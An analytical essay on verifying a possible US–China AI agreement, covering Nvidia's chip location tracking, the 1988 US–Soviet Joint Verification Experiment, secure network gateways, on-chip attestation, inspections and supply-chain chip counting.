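A charity could afford to fund a trial of a location check. Avellar and Grunewald's estimates for the firmware and a year of servers total less than $14 million. Transformer reports that the early demonstration on Nvidia's H100 used Google's cloud servers, so the servers need not be purpose-built.

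Chipmakers have lacked a motive to build tracking into their chips. Nvidia's trade group has publicly questioned whether tracking is feasible. But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) quotes Representative Foster as saying the company told him in private, "yeah, of course we can do this". Nvidia has not confirmed his account.

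Political pressure probably helped change Nvidia's position. It announced its tracking software seven months after the bill was introduced, and made the software compulsory for some foreign customers during a scandal over its chief executive. This partly supports the premise that companies need pressure to act, although no mandate was in force either time.

The premise is much stronger for secure hardware. A tamper-resistant enclosure or a second processor would raise the price of every chip, and few customers would ask for one. Someone else would have to pay, but that doesn't require an export law. A government could fund the development directly and leave deployment for a treaty. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse call for investment in this kind of technology and list "the possibility of unilateral control" among the pitfalls to avoid.

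### What a rollout would test

A large rollout would show how often the check is wrong. If it wrongly failed one in every 10,000 compliant chips, testing 100,000 chips daily would produce about ten false alarms a day. Testing all of the world's roughly 20 million frontier AI chips would produce about 2,000. An American regulator can repeat the test or call the owner, but under a treaty each alarm could become an accusation of cheating. Negotiators would therefore need to know the error rate before agreeing on what counts as evidence.

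Nvidia is well placed to measure this by comparing what it finds on its planned site visits with the software's output.

A rollout would also show what the system costs in practice. *Tracking AI Chips* (2026), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), examines cost-effectiveness and enforcement value. It found the timed signal to be the cheapest option, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). A year of operation would also show the cost of investigating false alarms and fixing servers that break.

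Smugglers would test the system too. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors allege that the defendants shipped the real servers to China and then filled a site with dummies that had manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection. Avellar and Grunewald conclude that inspectors should check that the machines work and look for tampered labels. Treaty inspectors would need the same advice, which came from ordinary enforcement before any chip tracking mandate existed.

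The mandate could also test methods that don't rely on the chip's own functions. Avellar and Grunewald suggest picking chips at random and giving their owners a day or two to send them to a nearby American embassy or consulate. If someone had moved 5 per cent of a large fleet, requests for 59 random chips would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one missing chip.

They think this would disrupt data centres very little, because operators in one study of 1,056 Nvidia chips already replaced about 0.45 per cent a year. That is true for an operator with 100,000 chips, which would replace about 450 a year anyway. But an operator with 2,000 would replace only nine, so 59 requests would be a nuisance. Under a treaty, an international depot could do the embassy's job, and Beijing could not complain that the chips were reporting to anyone.

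No results from a real deployment seem to be public yet. Nvidia has said how many chips its software covers and confirmed that the software can show which country a chip is in, but the company does not appear to have published the software's error rates, its running costs or the number of diverted chips it has found.

The argument has a serious gap, because a test whose results only Nvidia and the Commerce Department can see would give a Chinese negotiator no reason to trust the mechanism. The US government may want to keep those results secret, since a list of the system's failures would help smugglers.

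### What a rollout would leave untested

A unilateral rollout would not provide the proof Beijing asked Nvidia for in 2025, that its chips have no hidden functions. Customers in Malaysia or the Gulf would run the software without taking apart the chip or auditing its firmware, so even after a decade of smooth operation there, Chinese engineers would not know whether the chip does anything else.

The rollout also wouldn't show how well the check holds up against a state. A state might extract a chip's secret key, as Tee and Happel warn, and leave a decoy to answer the server. A smuggler with a few hundred chips would probably find it easier to use dummy servers and a false company. If nobody extracted a key during the rollout, that might only mean that nobody with the right laboratory had tried.

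Experience can also give false confidence. International inspectors missed Iraq's nuclear weapons programme before 1991 partly because most of their experience was in checking the facilities Iraq had declared. Avellar and Grunewald cite the case as a reason to combine several kinds of evidence.

Nvidia's software covers only Nvidia's products, and the five chips that Alpay and Alpay tested were all made by Nvidia. A treaty system would have to produce comparable results for chips from several manufacturers, including some that share no keys, firmware or update process with Nvidia.

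The rollout would also provide very little evidence on the hardest problem, verifying what chips compute. *Verification for International AI Governance* classes rules on data-centre computation as impossible to verify today, and better location data would hardly change that.

### The Joint Verification Experiment

Two countries can test a mechanism together, but the precondition argument assumes that one has to do it alone. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union jointly tested nuclear monitoring at each other's test sites to settle a dispute that had held up the 150-kiloton limit for more than a decade.

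The dispute was about how to measure the size of Soviet explosions. American seismologists estimated it from the waves that reached distant stations, using a formula based mainly on tests in Nevada. Hot rock under Nevada weakens these waves, so a Soviet explosion looked bigger than a Nevada explosion of the same size. For an 80-kiloton American test in Alaska, the formula gave 300 kilotons. Van der Vink and Paine explain that the US Air Force's reviewers recommended correcting for only about half of this bias. The US government then repeatedly accused Moscow of "likely" violations between 1981 and 1990.

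The treaty's protocol required the two countries to exchange data on explosions of known size, but only after ratification. The United States held back from ratifying because it said it couldn't measure explosions well enough, which delayed the data that would have helped it measure them. The exchange did not take place until June 1988.

President Reagan preferred a method called CORRTEX. Engineers drilled a second hole about ten metres from the bomb and lowered an electrical cable into it. When the bomb exploded, the shock wave crushed the cable, and instruments recorded how fast it grew shorter. The engineers then calculated the size of the explosion from this speed and the properties of the rock. The method was sensitive to small mistakes. For an explosion near the limit, misjudging the distance between bomb and cable by a metre could shift the estimate by about 50 kilotons.

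Moscow objected that such close access would let the United States spy on its nuclear secrets, much as Beijing now objects to chip tracking. Moscow dropped the objection in December 1987, before any joint test, in return for a deal that also allowed the seismic method it preferred. The monitoring team would choose between the two methods, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S.-Soviet Pact Calls for Joint Blast Verification System Tests*.

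Soviet scientists came to Nevada for the first explosion on 17 August 1988, and Americans went to Semipalatinsk in Soviet Central Asia for the second on 14 September. In Nevada, CORRTEX measured about 155 to 163 kilotons, over the treaty limit, while distant Soviet instruments recorded 140. The Soviet news agency TASS said 140 kilotons was the planned size and ran the story under the headline "American CORRTEX Registers American 'Violation'".

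The reading was consistent with an explosion of 140 kilotons, because the method's stated error was about 30 per cent. Both sides had their own measurements, and neither accused the other of cheating. If the United States had taken the same reading at a Soviet site, alone and in secret, it might well have reported another "likely" violation.

The White House nevertheless declared the method a success on the day of the second explosion. In a statement published by the Reagan Library (1988), it praised CORRTEX's "effectiveness and nonintrusiveness" and urged Moscow to accept routine use of the method. The Senate approved the treaty in September 1990.

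Supporters of the precondition argument can point out that the United States had already tried this form of CORRTEX four times in Nevada by itself. Without that work there might have been nothing to test jointly. But those trials used American explosions at an American site, so the equivalent for chips would be a trial in American data centres, which the mandate does not cover.

The order of events is also a problem for the argument. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment* attributes the tests to the thaw that began under Gorbachev, so relations improved before anyone had proved the device to both sides. The tests may have improved relations further. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team in Nevada, thought their main result was the personal contact with American nuclear physicists.

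Van der Vink and Paine are much less admiring. They think Washington opponents of a complete test ban promoted CORRTEX because it was useless for catching secret tests, since it requires a hole drilled beside the bomb in advance. Work on it took years away from the seismic network that a full ban would need. Both worked for organisations that ran seismic monitoring projects, so they were not neutral, but a former Reagan official publicly described the same motive in 1988.

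Similarly, a government that did not want limits on AI could insist on perfecting chip location checks first, even though those limits would depend on knowing what the chips compute.

### Trials without a mandate

Private scientists had begun a joint trial two years before the governments did. In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to demonstrate seismic monitoring inside the Soviet Union. Cochran, who helped negotiate the project, describes it in *The NRDC/Soviet Academy of Sciences Joint Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project* (1987). The partners installed three temporary stations around the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. The White House later turned down a proposal for 12 official stations, while still complaining that seismologists had no hard data from Soviet territory.

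Some chip research is already open enough for Chinese scientists to join in. Alpay and Alpay timed messages through RIPE Atlas, a worldwide network of volunteer measuring points, and published the identifiers of their measurements so anyone can recalculate the results. Tee and Happel released the code and data for their fingerprint test, which they ran on chips rented from a commercial cloud service. A laboratory in Beijing could repeat the test on any H200 it had access to, without US government permission or Nvidia's keys.

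These trials are small and weak on security. Alpay and Alpay acknowledge that their method suits a cooperative host, since an uncooperative one could refuse to run the test. Tee and Happel's fingerprint would need several rounds of skilled attackers trying to defeat it, and they say inside knowledge of the chip would help those attackers greatly. A mandate would be larger in scale, but it would not give outside attackers that knowledge.

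Voluntary schemes have a different weakness, which is that testing them provides little evidence about evasion. Before November 2026, operators could choose whether to install Nvidia's tracking software, and a company smuggling chips had a strong reason not to. A voluntary trial can still measure accuracy and false alarms among honest users.

A joint trial could test what each of these misses, though no government appears to have run one. It might use one data centre in each country, or a single site in a third country such as Singapore. Each government would run its own timing servers. The hosts would secretly move some of the chips, and the visitors would try to identify them. The two teams would then compare missed chips and false alarms. Chinese engineers could also take apart a sample of the devices.

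Export controls would be one obstacle to a joint chip trial. In 1979 the United States proposed putting an American seismic station in the Russian city of Obninsk. By the time Moscow accepted, Washington had tightened its rules on technology transfer after the Soviet intervention in Afghanistan and could no longer supply the equipment. A chip trial could fail in the same way if American law stopped Nvidia from showing its designs to Chinese engineers.

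American officials would also have a good reason to refuse. If Chinese engineers learned how to defeat the location check, smugglers might soon know too. The trial could avoid some of this risk by using a separate, openly designed device with no role in export enforcement. But then the mandate would not have helped to produce the trial's results.

### Whether a flawed system is better than none

A known but flawed system can do harm. The seismic formula of the 1980s produced numbers that led Washington to make accusations that Moscow knew or believed to be false. A chip check with an unknown error rate could lead to similar accusations. A weakness that only one government has found would be worse, because that government could cheat while its rival believed the system was working.

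On the other hand, negotiators can change a system that exists. Moscow feared that a particular cable in a particular hole would be used for spying, so diplomats had something definite to discuss, and the deal they reached allowed a second method. If Beijing objects to a working location check, the two governments can argue about who holds the keys, who runs the servers and who may open the device. If no working check exists when both want a deal, they may have to wait years for one or accept inspectors in every large data centre.

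This is a good reason to start building and testing now, particularly the secure hardware that takes longest. It is a much weaker reason for a chip tracking mandate, which would mostly test the mechanism that is closest to ready, and would test it under American control and against smugglers rather than states. The mandate would contribute more if Commerce published the error rates and let outsiders examine the tamper protection it studies. Neither step would require China's consent, but both could help smugglers beat the system, and the bill's sponsors mainly want to stop smuggling.

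## Verification when Chinese AI runs on Chinese chips

Beijing's complaints in 2025 concerned Nvidia's chips, which by the first half of 2026 made up only about a third of the AI accelerators shipped in China. If an agreement had to cover only Huawei's Ascend series and other domestic accelerators, no American company would hold the chips' keys, write their firmware or control their updates, so Chinese distrust of Nvidia would matter much less.

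An agreement would have to cover both Chinese and American chips for years, because Chinese companies still own and buy a great many of Nvidia's. Chinese chips also create a new problem, since Washington would have to trust hardware that Chinese companies designed.

### When Huawei holds the keys

Attestation by an Ascend chip would depend on a key from Huawei. A smuggler would have to extract an Nvidia chip's key from the hardware, but the Chinese government could ask Huawei for a copy of an Ascend chip's key. A decoy in a declared data centre could then use the copied key to impersonate a chip that was somewhere else. Tamper-proofing would not prevent this, because the government could get the key without tampering with the chip.

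When Chinese data centres switch from Nvidia to Huawei chips, Beijing mostly stops having to worry that the chips do more than a foreign seller admits. But Washington, as a foreign inspector, then has a serious worry that the chips report less than they should. A US chip tracking mandate has no bearing on that worry, which Washington would have even if Congress had never proposed one.

### Mechanisms in each country's own chips

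Each country could build verification into its own chips and let the other inspect them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025), a working paper from the American think tank RAND, describes how this might work. Secure boot would make the chip run only approved system software, which would then sign certificates stating which code and data had produced a given AI model. Confidential computing hides data even from the owner of the machine that processes it, so inspectors could test a model without seeing it. Huawei is among the companies that have built or announced a version of confidential computing.

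A chip's system software needs approval, normally from the chip's maker. Baker and colleagues suggest that engineers could transfer this authority to the inspecting side by revoking the maker's key. Huawei would then need American permission to install new firmware on an Ascend chip, which is close to the outside control that Chinese state media warned about in 2025.

Another, milder proposal covers chips that need a licence to keep running. A small, known set of Chinese chips would issue the licences, and inspectors would monitor everything those chips sent. The Americans could see each licence but could not refuse one.

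Either arrangement works only if the Americans believe that the chip matches its design. They could read the firmware fairly easily. *Verification for International AI Governance*, the Oxford-led study, notes that Huawei and Microsoft already let governments examine source code in tightly controlled rooms. The circuits would be much harder to check because the Americans, like a Chinese buyer of Nvidia's chips, could not fully examine a finished chip without destroying it.

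The inspectors would therefore need to follow the chip through design and manufacture, and even that might not be enough. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey by Ilhan and colleagues, who concluded that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. An attacker could hide a malicious function in a purchased circuit design block, alter the chemical treatment of individual transistors, or swap a piece of silicon during packaging. Software updates could not repair any of these changes.

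China would have to let American inspectors into its chip design offices and factories. The inspectors would learn which foreign machines the factories depend on and how many working chips they produce, and Washington could use both facts to tighten its export controls. The spying objection of 2025 would therefore still apply, but to inspectors rather than to a function in the chip. Nvidia and TSMC would have similar reasons to keep Chinese inspectors out.

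### The case for and against putting the check on the chip

*Verification for International AI Governance* gives several reasons to want on-chip mechanisms despite all this. AI chips are physical objects that inspectors can count, they come from few suppliers, and they differ clearly from the chips in ordinary computers. They also run the computations that an agreement would regulate. Few people without a state's resources could tamper with something so small and complex. A government could also combine checking with enforcement, for example by requiring a licence for a chip to run at full speed.

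Baker and colleagues add that on-chip mechanisms could leave the smallest margin of error, because every other method has to infer from outside what a chip is doing.

However, the study points out that new on-chip features require new chips, which would take several years to replace a meaningful share of the old ones. Chipmakers would also have to reveal trade secrets for the other side to trust the new chips. If they refused, governments could use older, simpler chips that inspectors can check but that are much slower, or accept advanced chips that might contain a backdoor. These objections concern new features, and the study considers the confidential computing already in some chips very useful, though it warns that a capable state might break it.

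Researchers have already found flaws in chip security features. According to Baker and colleagues, a graduate student with a laptop broke the security module in Intel's processors in 2020. Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own security technologies and those of its rival AMD. Fixing a hardware flaw could mean replacing millions of chips.

Two of the advantages of on-chip verification are also weaker when Chinese AI runs on Chinese chips. A second supply chain in China means more suppliers to watch, and Beijing would regard built-in enforcement as a reason to refuse. On-chip verification therefore looks least promising in this case.

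### Separate devices that both sides design

A device beside the AI chips can be much simpler than the chips. Engineers can make it with an older manufacturing process, and *Verification for International AI Governance* notes that inspectors can reliably image single-layer chips of that kind. The two countries could also watch the production together. According to the study, off-chip devices might take as little as several months to design, build and deploy, which seems optimistic for equipment that must withstand attacks by a state.

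Cankaya and colleagues propose a design in which no processor needs the trust of both sides. Their "secure gateway" would sit on every data line between a data centre and the outside world:

1. The gateway overwrites technical fields in each message that could carry hidden information, and it releases messages on a fixed schedule so that their timing carries little information either.
2. It computes a hash of the contents. A hash is a short fingerprint of data that changes if anyone alters the data.
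3. Only the hashes go to the inspecting side. An optical splitter, a passive component that divides the light in a fibre, gives the data centre's operator a copy of that signal, so the operator can check that nothing else gets out.
4. Later, the inspectors choose some hashes and ask the operator for the original data. The operator sends it to a secure facility, which checks it without showing it to the inspectors.

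Some of the overwritten fields need unpredictable values, and whoever chose those values could use them to send messages. Each side therefore commits to a secret number, both then reveal their numbers, and a computer combines them into a result that neither side controls.

The inspectors would need to check only a random sample of records. If an operator misreported one record in every thousand, 3,200 checks would have a 96 per cent chance of catching at least one false record, however much traffic there was.

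The main weakness is that an operator could hide information in the AI's answers, because small variations in them look like normal noise. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that an operator could hide 0.1 bits in each token, a model's unit of text. A data centre with 200,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, could then leak 40 million bits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. This worst case assumes the operator controls all the answers. Making the computations exactly repeatable would prevent much of this leakage, and the Chinese company DeepSeek has published software that does this for one of its models.

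The gateway would also not stop a forbidden computation inside the building. It would only make the results harder to get out, provided there was no hidden radio or other link. Nobody has built such a gateway yet. According to the proposal, a demonstration device should take a small team of engineers a few months.

China would have to accept a device on every outside line, monitoring of the building, and storage of its own traffic for as long as the agreement required. Chinese engineers could examine every bit that went to the Americans, which is a good answer to the complaint about spying. The arrangement only partly answers the complaint about remote disabling. The AI chips would keep running, but all traffic passes through the gateway, so a fault or sabotage there could cut the data centre off from its customers.

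The gateway works the same way for Nvidia and Huawei chips. For a country that uses both, this is a big advantage over any on-chip mechanism.

### Inspectors and measurements

Inspections could start before any of this equipment exists. According to *Verification for International AI Governance*, a visitor to a data centre would see little beyond the layout, machines and cables that an inspector is there to check. The paper also recommends that governments keep AI data centres away from military sites, so that visits do not expose unrelated secrets.

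Inspectors could not frequently examine all of the millions of AI chips that already exist. They could check a site thoroughly once, leave cameras and seals, and return at random times or when the operator replaces equipment. China would have to accept foreign inspectors at its sites, as it did in principle when it signed the test ban treaty. It could still object that the inspectors might spy, but the objection about remote disabling would not apply.

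Power readings are less intrusive if they are coarse. Measuring a single chip's power use a thousand times a second may allow someone to extract data from it, but averages over many chips do not carry that risk. Averages also reveal little about what the chips compute. Scher and Thiergart doubt that inspectors could reliably recognise forbidden work from power use if a state were trying to disguise it. Power data is more useful for finding undeclared data centres, but inspectors would need information about the country's electricity grid, which is also sensitive.

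Limits on network connections may be more promising. Training a large model across many chips requires them to exchange enormous amounts of data, while answering users' questions in text requires little. Scher and Thiergart suggest wiring chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to everything else. The groups could still run finished models but could not efficiently train a large one together. Inspectors could check the wiring without seeing any code, regardless of who made the chips.

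This would suit only data centres that China had agreed not to use for large training runs. Beijing might dislike that restriction more than the inspection.

### Rerunning declared work

Inspectors could find out what the chips computed by repeating some of the work. The operator would keep a record of every job, and a facility that both sides trusted would rerun a sample and compare the results. The operator would then have to show that the unchecked chip-hours were too few for a forbidden training run.

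A small share of unaccounted chip time can be enough for a prohibited training run. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty led by the United States and China that would ban training runs above 10^24 operations. A data centre with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If inspectors account for 90 per cent of them and each chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, the remaining 720,000 chip-hours would be enough for about 1.04 × 10^24 operations, just over the limit.

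With Chinese chips, the inspectors would also have to know how fast the chips were. If Huawei understated an Ascend chip's speed by half, the inspectors would underestimate its spare capacity by half. They could avoid this by testing chips they picked at random.

Distrust of American chips could matter most at the shared facility. *Verification for International AI Governance* describes a facility in a neutral country, where nothing would go in or out without both sides' consent. Each side might keep the right to wipe the facility's memory. The facility would use confidential computing, which is available on Nvidia chips such as the H100, so China would have to load some of its most valuable models onto American hardware.

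Using Huawei's Ascend chips would let China avoid this, but the Americans would then worry about their own secret tests. Cankaya and colleagues suggest rerunning the work on the same kind of hardware and using network devices to control what data leaves, so that nobody has to trust the chips. Alternatively, software could imitate the original chip, but it would have to reproduce the chip's exact rounding, since different hardware gives slightly different results. The work Cankaya and colleagues cite models Nvidia's chips, so someone would have to do the same for Huawei's.

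A sealed building with no outside connection would reduce both fears, because a backdoor that cannot send anything out is of little use to a spy. The two governments would still need to monitor the building, which requires information to leave it. There is no publicly known robust solution to the security problems of such a facility.

| Method | What China would have to accept | Objections from 2025 that apply | Intrusiveness | Readiness |
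|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanisms in Chinese chips | American access to designs, code and factories | Spying, and outside control if Americans approve firmware | Very high | Several years |
| Jointly designed gateways | A device on every outside line and long storage of traffic | Mainly disruption or a later break-in | Moderate | Demonstration within months, wide use later |
| Inspectors and coarse power readings | Visits, cameras and meters | Spying by visitors | Moderate | Visits at once |
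| Reruns in a shared facility | Sending models and data there | Spying, especially on American chips | High | Probably years |

### Counting chips from two supply chains

Separate supply chains may reduce China's distrust of the hardware but make it harder to know how much of it exists. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips from the factory to searching for secret data centres, and their approach depends on a narrow supply chain. TSMC knows roughly how many advanced chips it has made for Nvidia, but it would have no record of chips from a Chinese factory. Beijing would have to let inspectors in to count those.

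A factory could hide many AI chips by slightly overstating how many are faulty. A Chinese plant that processed 10,000 silicon wafers a month, each with room for 60 large AI chips, would make 600,000 chips, some of them faulty. If it could pass off working chips equal to 1% of that total as scrap, it would hide 6,000 chips a month, or 72,000 a year. Inspectors would need to watch scrap being tested and destroyed as well as count the finished chips. They could also check the count against purchases of high-bandwidth memory, but this would be harder if China also made its own.

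Scher and colleagues warn that supply chains are more likely to loosen the longer an agreement takes. But their draft combines supply-chain records with compulsory reporting, intelligence, power monitoring, whistleblowers and inspections at short notice. Apart from the supply-chain records, these methods work about equally well whoever made the chips. The draft would also ban groups of chips more powerful than 16 H100s outside monitored sites, so inspectors would need an agreed way to convert the computing power of Ascend chips into H100 equivalents.

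The loss of a shared supply chain could also weaken enforcement. Baker and colleagues list export controls among the possible responses to a serious violation, but these would threaten China less if it made all its own chips. The loss to Washington would be real but limited, because the United States already withholds its best chips and cannot threaten to cut off what it does not sell. The stronger threat is to cut off the foreign machines that Chinese chip factories still need, but the Match Act would use up some of that leverage too.

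China's independence in chips could even make an agreement easier for Beijing to sign, since a later dispute would be less likely to leave its data centres without chips. Still, I think separate supply chains do more harm to verification than good. Countries can design verification that doesn't require trusting a particular device, but an agreement has little value if neither side knows how many chips the other has.

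### Which methods distrust of tracking would affect most

The methods most exposed to Chinese suspicion use functions inside American chips, such as location checks and attestation on Nvidia hardware in China. They rely on the same vendor, keys and often software as the system Washington wants for export enforcement. Reruns on American chips in a shared facility are the next most exposed. American-made gateways or sensors would also arouse suspicion, though much less if Chinese engineers could take them apart and supply some of the components.

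Chinese distrust of US chip tracking least affects inspectors, coarse power readings and limits on wiring. Beijing may fear that inspectors are spies, but that fear is far older than chip tracking, and the mandate adds little to it. Mechanisms in Chinese chips would also be largely unaffected, but Washington would have the most trouble trusting them.

The least exposed methods are better at showing where chips are and how they are connected than what they compute. An agreement that regulated computations would probably require rerunning some of them on chips that both countries were willing to use. Even then, Beijing could limit its reliance on American hardware to one shared building, where Chinese engineers could inspect the equipment and watch every connection, instead of trusting American functions in data centres across the country.
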